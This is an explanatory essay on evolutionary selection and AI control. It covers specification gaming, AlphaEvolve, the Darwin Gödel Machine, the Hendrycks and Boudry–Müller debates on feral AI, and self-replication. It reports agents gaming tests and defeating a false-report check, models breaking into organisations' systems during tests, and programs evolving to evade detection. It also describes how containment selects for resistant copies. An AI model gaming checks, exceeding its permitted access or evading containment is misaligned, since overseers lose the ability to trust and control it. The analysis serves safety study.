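The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never been told about. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases reduced the failures in longer simulated conversations. The improvements were partial. In two runs on flattery with the full system, the best methods closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

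The agents' methods did better than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts and warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the tests.

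They did not check whether the repairs last through extensive further training. This omission matters because commercial models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could bring a failure back or create a new one.

All these repairs work only if somebody has noticed the failure. To use inoculation, a developer must suspect that the training tasks reward cheating, and to use steering, a developer needs examples of the bad behaviour to find the internal values behind it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a failure that has no test, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a model to predict each new generation's failures from those of earlier ones, but have not yet shown that this works.

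Developers have missed serious failures. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits, but still finds it difficult to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

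## Evolutionary search under a criterion that people set

Gradient descent requires a slope for everything it adjusts. Software can calculate one for a parameter in a neural network, but not for the number of legs on a robot or the choice of a command in a program, because these cannot change by a tiny amount. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need slopes. It works on anything that software can vary and score, including the earlier one-parameter model, whose answer to an input of 2 should be 6:

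1. The software starts with a population of candidates, here the values 0, 1, 2 and 6 for *w*.
2. It scores each candidate. The score is again the squared error, so lower is better.
3. It selects the two best candidates as parents and discards the others.
4. It makes two copies of each parent and changes every copy by a small random amount.
5. The copies become the new population, and the software returns to step 2.

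The search might go like this, with losses in brackets:

| Generation | Candidates | Parents selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (36), 1 (16), 2 (4), 6 (36) | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 (19.36), 1.5 (9), 1.7 (6.76), 2.4 (1.44) | 1.7 and 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 (11.56), 1.9 (4.84), 2.2 (2.56), 2.9 (0.04) | 2.2 and 2.9 |

Half of the random changes made a copy worse than its parent, but the best loss still fell from 4 to 0.04 because the software kept only the better candidates. Researchers call the scoring rule a fitness function. In biology, fitness is the number of descendants a variant leaves, and here the score determines that number.

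Evolution is a breeder scenario when people set the selection criterion and control reproduction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, in which people decide which animals mate.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a formula to predict how far a trait will move in one generation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

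The selection differential is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait that passes from parents to offspring. Suppose simulated robots walk 10 metres on average before they fall over, and the selected parents average 16. If heritability is 0.5, the response is half the selection differential of 6 metres, so the offspring should average 13 metres. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things they could not pass on, such as a lucky starting position. The same arithmetic applies to noisy scores, where a candidate that scored 4 had an expected true value of 2.

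Selection on one trait also moves other traits that vary with it, which breeders call a correlated response. Its size is

correlated response = response × (inherited covariance of the two traits) / (inherited variance of the selected trait).

The fraction is the average change in the second trait for each unit of inherited change in the first. If robots that inherit an extra metre of walking distance also tend to inherit an extra 2 centimetres of height, the 3-metre response will make the next generation about 6 centimetres taller, even though nobody scored height.

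A breeder who has measured these quantities can forecast the next generation fairly well, but not the hundredth, because selection uses up variation and new mutations can change which traits vary together.

Correlations can also protect a trait that selection would otherwise remove. In one simulation that Lehman and colleagues describe, digital organisms secreted a substance that helped their neighbours. When researchers increased the penalty for producing it, most populations quickly lost the genes for it, but a few kept them, even when the experiment was repeated many times. In those populations, the genes often overlapped with metabolic genes that the organisms needed, so a mutation could rarely remove one without damaging the other. A developer who selects against an unwanted behaviour could have the same difficulty if it shares code with behaviour that raises the score.

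### Unintended results in digital evolution

Many of the accounts Lehman and colleagues collected from researchers describe specification gaming. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over.

Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. Some very tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold, but when he watched them he saw that they were not jumping. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, and it toppled head first so that its foot swung up into the air.

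In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring programs higher if they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspect the simulator. The evolved programs applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

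Charles Ofria's experiment shows that programs can evolve to pass a test without meeting the criterion it is meant to enforce. He wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

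Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

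Ofria's organisms were far too simple to plan to deceive him. Deleting those that failed the test was enough to favour any mutation that made an organism behave differently during it. This gives some support to METR's worry that a model which misbehaves less in evaluations may only have learned to evade detection. It also suggests measuring behaviour where it matters as well as in a separate test.

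These accounts do not show how often evolutionary searches go wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on researchers' mailing lists and chose 32 cases from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that went as planned. The collection also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and Lehman and colleagues think many others are missing from published papers because these report only the final, successful experiment. They believe a gap between the intended criterion and the actual one is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field, but they propose a survey to measure how common surprises are.

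Some surprises were welcome. Researchers used one search to look for ways a six-legged robot could walk if it used each leg more or less than usual. They had assumed that walking without any foot touching the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

### AlphaEvolve

Random changes to a program usually break it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses language models to propose the changes instead. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each new program. The models rewrite some of the better programs, and the highest-scoring results become the basis for further changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the selection method rewards high scores but also preserves variety,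 for example in program length.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The evolved programs usually searched for a solution rather than being solutions themselves. Each search program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and was scored on the quality of what it found. One slow request to a language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched millions of possibilities.

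The user's knowledge affected what the models proposed. One problem was to find the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property. AlphaEvolve did poorly until the researchers gave it the achievable size, but not the method for reaching it. It then improved immediately and eventually found several sets of about that size. Designers can therefore influence the variation as well as the selection by giving the models information, which they cannot do with random mutation.

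Writing a good evaluator was harder. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited faults in the evaluator or the problem's set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem in a few hours or less. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use the system, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if most of the work comes after the first attempt, when the user sees from the results what they forgot to specify.

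VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that Google has applied the system to its data centres, chip designs and AI training systems. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs but not itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied evolution to coding agents, which use a language model to write and edit software. Since an agent is also software, it can edit its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they tested each change instead.

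Their system keeps an archive, which starts with one simple agent. In each round:

1. The software selects a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's test results and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well.
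5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The probability of selecting an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30 per cent but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the software is slightly more likely to select it. This gives weaker agents a chance to lead to something better.

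The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one feature removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always selects the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
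| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The archive seems to have mattered most, since the system made little or no progress without it. Self-modification mattered less than the system's name suggests, since the system still achieved more than half of the improvement on each benchmark when the unimproved starting agent made every change.

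The language models inside the agents stayed fixed, so all the gains came from the code around them. For example, the system replaced a tool that could only overwrite whole files with one that could change a single passage. Such improvements can also be useful with other models. When the researchers switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot did not transfer as well, scoring 36.8 per cent with the same newer model, compared with 35.6 per cent for the starting agent.

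Zhang and colleagues also tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent achieved a perfect score by defeating the check for false reports instead of solving the problem. The next best agent did reduce false reports but scored 1.67 out of 2, so a designer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the wrong agent.

### What the designer keeps and gives up

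The designer of an evolutionary search can set the criterion and change it when the results are wrong, as Krcah and Ofria did. Extra computing power doesn't help if the criterion stays wrong. If somebody had entered 8 instead of 6 as the correct answer in the search for *w*, the population would have passed the intended value of 3 and settled near 4. Making more copies in each generation would probably have got it there sooner. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a similar result for a mathematical model of agents that generate and test variants of themselves. When the evaluator in their model is mistaken, more search leads the agents to the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance keeps improving.

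The designer also controls reproduction. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own code, but it cannot change the rules for selecting parents or keeping agents in the archive. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, therefore regards the system as a form of breeding, though other writers think it is moving towards evolution that nobody directs. Designers can give up some of this control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

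Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, mutation stopped entirely. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that did not mutate had a short-term advantage, but the population could no longer adapt.

Finally, the designer can stop the search. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolation and with strict time limits, neither of which required understanding what had evolved. Their archive also records which agent each new one came from and what changed, so people can trace a fault to the change that introduced it. Stopping a search does not withdraw programs already in use, but engineers can replace those like any other software.

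The designer gives up control over the form of the solution. This matters little when people can check the result independently of how the search found it. Georgiev and colleagues could not easily interpret the search programs that AlphaEvolve evolved, but they could study the mathematical objects those programs found. In one case, other AI systems proved that a construction worked, and proof-checking software verified the proof. No such proof is available for a coding agent, because passing a set of tasks does not establish how it will behave on other tasks.

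An experiment by Adrian Thompson shows how a solution can depend on conditions that its designer never thought to specify. He evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip, scoring each circuit on how well it distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, a circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at his laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts had been affecting it electromagnetically. To get a circuit that worked in a colder room or on another chip, he would have had to include those conditions in the scoring.

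## Selection that no one sets

Krcah's jumping creatures and Thompson's circuits evolved under a score that somebody had written. Evolution can also happen without one. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates in terms general enough to cover software:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in some trait.
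- **Heredity.** Later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- **Differential reproduction.** Individuals with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of descendants.

Heredity doesn't require exact copying. Hendrycks counts it as heredity when a developer reuses an old model's data or architecture, or when a new agent imitates an old one. The conditions for selection also hold in dog breeding, where breeders choose which dogs reproduce, so they don't determine whether a person or the environment decides which variants spread.

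Suppose 10 per cent of the agents on a network belong to a variant that leaves 1.2 copies per generation, while the others leave 1.0:

| Generation | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant's share | 10% | 19% | 32% | 49.8% | 54% | 81% | 96% |

The variant is in the majority after 13 generations, although no individual agent has changed. An engineer who inspected one agent of each type at the start and at the end would find the same two programs. Thirteen human generations take more than three centuries, but software that copies itself daily goes through 13 generations in less than two weeks.

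### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found an equation that describes such changes in any population:

*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

- *z* is an individual's value for the trait, here 1 for the variant and 0 for the others. Its average, *z̄*, is therefore the variant's share, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that share over one generation.
- *w* is an individual's fitness, and *w̄* is the average fitness, which starts at 1.02.
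- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, and it measures selection.
- E(*w* × Δ*z*) measures what happens in copying. Here Δ*z* is the difference between an individual and its own offspring, and E means the average over all individuals. If every copy is exact, this term is zero.

In the first generation, the average of *w* × *z* is 0.12. Subtracting 1.02 × 0.10 gives a covariance of 0.018, and dividing that by 1.02 gives a change of about 0.018, so the share rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent. If one in ten of the variant's copies reverted to the ordinary type, the copying term would be −0.012 and the share would reach only 10.6 per cent. If one in five reverted, the share would fall.

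People who want to stop a variant from spreading can therefore make it less fit or disrupt its copying. They can also remove the variation, since the covariance is zero when all individuals are alike. However, the equation holds for any set of fitnesses, so it cannot predict which traits will be fit in a given environment.

### Digital organisms without a goal

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that he wrote the first replicator by hand and let its descendants mutate while they competed for memory and processor time. He gave them no task or score. The ancestor had 80 instructions, but parasites soon evolved with as few as 45. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Later programs resisted the parasites or exploited them.

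The parasites spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy, as long as there are hosts nearby. Nobody had written a rule that favoured them. But Ray had supplied a working replicator, so it remained an open question whether one could arise by itself.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started from random bytes. Their main experiment worked as follows:

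1. The software creates 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which do things like move a pointer, copy a byte or repeat a loop.
2. It pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result. Either half can overwrite itself or the other.
3. It separates the halves and returns them to the population.
4. It changes a small number of bytes at random and starts again. Each round is an epoch.

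The software never adds or removes a program, so a replicator can spread only by overwriting others. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole population, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. They ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

| Version | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
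| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |

The handwritten replicator often took over within 128 epochs. A replicator present at the start would often have taken over as quickly, so few of the takeovers can have come from starting populations that happened to contain one. Mutation was not necessary for them to emerge. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

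The choice of programming language strongly affected whether replicators appeared. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and it spread readily once they put it in. People who design such an environment can therefore influence whether replicators appear, even if they set no selection criterion. However, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not have a general theory of which environments allow replicators to appear.

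### Evolution in a simulated market

Prices can also determine which programs survive. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged it one unit for every token (a short piece of text) that it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software took the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite it with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent. In a third condition without payments, the software replaced two agents at random each round. These are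 the averages over ten runs of each:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

When agents are charged for tokens, one that writes 309 per answer loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that writes 160 lasts until its seventeenth. The market therefore favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy also collapsed, although the market did not reward wrong answers, because the model gets more sums right when it writes out its working. Animal breeders call this a correlated response. The agents could not have planned it, since they had no memory, feedback or information about the payments.

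Accuracy also rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the rewriting may itself tend to produce more careful prompts. Selection may therefore not account for all of the improvement in the market with fines for mistakes.

The experiment is good evidence that putting a price on one trait can ruin another, but much weaker evidence that AI agents are evolving in real markets. The researchers wrote the payment rules and picked two traits they knew to be linked. They describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. Real customers who checked the sums would have stopped buying. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields nobody checks the answers, and that most real systems have to pay for tokens or limit them.

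### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection will shape advanced AI whatever its developers intend. His argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection applies to anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, whether or not it is alive.
2. AI agents will meet them. Companies, armies and individuals will want different agents, developers will base new agents on old ones, and some agents will be more widely adopted than others.
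3. Competition will make this selection strong. Organisations that have people check every decision will lose to those that delegate more to AI, so human oversight will weaken.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intent.
5. Agents more intelligent than people could anticipate and counter attempts to contain them.

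He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and that people may lose control of them. Some developers could build unselfish agents, but selfish ones would outcompete them.

The first two premises are easy to accept, but they are also true of dog breeding, where people control the selection. For the third, Hendrycks cites the history of AI, in which developers moved from programs like Deep Blue to neural networks. Those developers did give up transparency for performance, but they chose to do so. Hendrycks also accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition.

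Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it should usually do better. He also expects an agent that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a company's daily work depends on it, to outlast one that is easy to switch off. The switch-off example is more convincing because it only requires the agent to be inconvenient to replace, without assuming a dishonest customer. The lawbreaking example depends on whether the agent's owner would keep using it after a lawsuit.

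Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. He writes that an AI which automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a steam drill that replaced workers was selfish too. Selfishness in this sense may well spread, but that does not imply that the agents will resist control.

### Domestication and ferality

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), arguing that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Human Progress explains that the difference is who controls reproduction. People decide which dogs mate, and breeders have selected against dogs that attack humans. House cats are only partly domesticated because most roam and choose their own mates, while animals that escape and breed without human control are feral.

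Boudry and Friederich argue that selection should make AI less selfish, because companies, regulators and customers all favour AI that is obedient and helpful. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They contrast breeder scenarios with ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, and think current research may soon lead from breeder scenarios to ecosystem ones.

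They also think evolvable AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Their example, given in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve by design. It might find and add code that it needs to survive, which the technology site Stuff compares to the way genes pass between organisms that are not parent and offspring.

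### The dispute in PNAS

Müller and colleagues rejected the comparison with domestic animals. Boudry answered them in an essay that quotes their objections at length, and then in a letter to PNAS. They replied in July 2026.

The first objection is that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can download, alter and copy an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if the original company selects for obedience, later users may select for the ability to hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and this was still domestication. He thinks that if breeders have different aims, AIs are less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He also argues that if criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from their intentions, as with cigarettes designed to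 be addictive.

Variety in the selectors' aims protects people only against traits that the selectors disagree about. Users with different aims may all want AI to be cheap, and in the simulated market, cost pressure alone was enough to destroy accuracy. A company that has released a model's parameters also cannot correct or withdraw the altered versions that other people produce, even if each version is exactly what somebody wanted.

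Another objection is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, whereas farmers have selected cattle for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which helps an animal escape. Müller and colleagues think that selecting for cognitive ability closes the gap that allows people to stay in control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which after decades of improvement far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance does not come with intelligence, and that somebody has to program it or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

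Chess programs show that ability and control can be independent, but they can only choose moves on a board. A coding agent that is good at finding software faults for its work can use the same skill to get past restrictions, even without a desire for dominance. Anthropic's models, which were not trained by blind evolution, broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Boudry is probably right that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, but people can lose control of a system that has no such drive.

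The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues believe language models are already competent deceivers, which makes it hard for anyone to select the safe ones. Boudry thinks most apparent deception is the model continuing a story, since a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say. He adds that companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception reduces fitness. That holds only if the companies detect the deception, but when Ofria deleted the organisms that failed his test, the survivors evolved to behave differently during it.

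*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that as AI systems grow more complex, people will inevitably have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but customers who then run a million tasks should expect about ten. Dog breeders also judge by behaviour, but one dangerous dog can injure only a few people. "Inevitably" may be too strong, since researchers can already detect some dispositions from a model's internal values, although they usually have to know what they are looking for.

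Finally, Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt at containment selects for the ability to get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million ordinary copies of a program are at large, along with 200 that are harder to remove. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones:

| Clean-ups | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies |
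|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 |

Three clean-ups remove almost the whole population, but nearly all the remaining copies are resistant. If these copies multiply, the same method will work only half as well as it should on the next outbreak. If the defenders repeat the clean-up several more times before that happens, they may eliminate the remaining copies. The outcome depends on how fast the program spreads compared with how fast people act.

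Boudry accepts that feral AIs would probably be very hard to eradicate, and notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. He expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This gives some reassurance about humanity's survival but not about control, because a permanent arms race would mean that people had failed to stop the process.

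### What both sides accept

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that breeding and blind evolution are fundamentally different, even though both meet Lewontin's conditions. Both also think that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and that people should prevent AI agents from replicating freely in the wild. Boudry thinks such agents should probably be banned outright, and finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice. Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely.

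They still disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues compared it to a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI for its whole history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach people were known before the pandemic and that stricter rules could have restricted them. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow evolution without human control to begin.

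Their case for acting now rests on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports low-cost precautions well, but it gives less support to their main recommendation, "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction, because such control might be expensive and unachievable where people already share open-weight models.

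Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until somebody makes it measurable. They propose checking every AI deployment for five properties. Two of the experiments described above would compare like this:

| Property | *Computational Life* | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself or creates new instances | Yes | No, separate software does |
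| Passes on lasting changes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a source of variation | Yes | Yes |
| Is under selection | Yes | Yes |
| Can reach outside systems | No | No |

Random bytes in an isolated program have four of the five properties, so counting properties is a poor way to judge danger. Access to outside systems matters far more for a capable agent than for a 64-byte program. Rana and Singh's more practical proposals are to set fixed limits, such as forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing by themselves, and to record which prompts, memories and models each agent came from. People could use these records to trace an agent's lineage, as they can with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

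### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research, have made a more sweeping argument about selection. They call it substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a system is made of. It concerns a hypothetical AI that can maintain itself without people, including the machines that mine its materials, make its chips and supply its power. The argument goes roughly as follows:

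1. The parts of such a system vary, and they affect their surroundings in many ways, most of which nobody intended.
2. Parts whose effects help to keep them running, or lead to more parts like them, become more common.
3. Artificial hardware needs different conditions from people. Making chips requires extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, for example, and the oxygen that people breathe corrodes metal.
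4. Over time, the system therefore changes its surroundings to suit its own upkeep, until people can no longer live there.
5. No control mechanism can prevent this permanently, because it would have to detect and correct more effects than it could ever model.

Landry and Ellen think the drift would occur even in a single system that began with good goals, because selection would also act on any parts meant to enforce those goals. Their argument, unlike Hendrycks's, does not rely on competition between companies or on selfish agents.

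Landry and Ellen assume a self-sufficient AI, which is a long way from present technology, since AI hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations that people run. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to replace humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help, and keep getting better at it. This does not refute Landry and Ellen, but it means that people could avoid the problem by never letting AI become self-sufficient.

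Selection also needs heritable variation, and engineers can almost eliminate that in software. A 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would miss only about one in 10<sup>77</sup> random copying errors. With no variation, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection has no effect. Landry and Ellen can reply that hardware wears out in different ways and that a learning system changes with experience, and that checksums prevent neither. This reply is partly convincing, but their argument then depends on how much of this variation passes to later parts.

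The fifth premise is the least secure. A controller could keep the air breathable and the temperature moderate as a thermostat does, by responding to errors without tracking every effect of every machine. The human body is a partial precedent. Its cells vary and divide, and those that divide too fast have an advantage over their neighbours. The body usually suppresses these cells for decades, although it sometimes fails and cancer develops.

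Landry and Ellen would say that decades are not enough, since they claim only that control must fail eventually. But their argument is informal, and they give no rate. In the Price equation, the speed of change depends on how strongly a trait affects fitness and how reliably it is inherited. Nobody has measured either for a self-sufficient artificial system, because none exists. The drift could take ten years or ten million, and people would have far more opportunity to correct it if it took ten million.

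## Programs that copy themselves

Selection requires copies, but most software relies on people or other programs to copy it. Boudry and Müller and colleagues, who disagree about much else, both want to prevent AI agents from copying themselves freely. How hard that will be depends on what self-copying requires, how fast copies can spread and how close AI systems are to copying themselves.

### Von Neumann's automaton

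In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. The first machine could follow a complete description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so a complete one would seem to need to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution was to use the same description in two ways. His machine has three working parts:

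1. A constructor reads any description and builds the machine it describes.
2. A copier duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor and the copier, then puts the new copy of the description into the new machine.

The description covers only these three parts. The constructor follows it as instructions and the copier duplicates it as data, so the description never has to describe itself. Biologists later discovered that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

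In von Neumann's automaton, a change in the description passes to every later generation as long as the machine can still reproduce, but damage to its other parts is not inherited. The automaton therefore has heredity, and copying errors can give it variation.

Copying an AI model involves similar parts. The model's parameters are stored in a file, which a computer can run to produce answers or copy like any other file. The file does nothing by itself, so something has to act as the controller and start the copy on another machine. People normally do this, and tests of AI replication check whether a model can do it itself.

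### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy produces in one generation. Suppose each copy of a program makes 3 new ones and then stops, and defenders remove a fraction *c* of the new copies before they can copy themselves. Then

R = 3(1 − *c*).

Starting from 100 copies, the population would change like this:

| Share removed | R | Copies after 10 generations |
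|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5,767 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 619 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 35 |
| 80% | 0.6 | Fewer than 1 |

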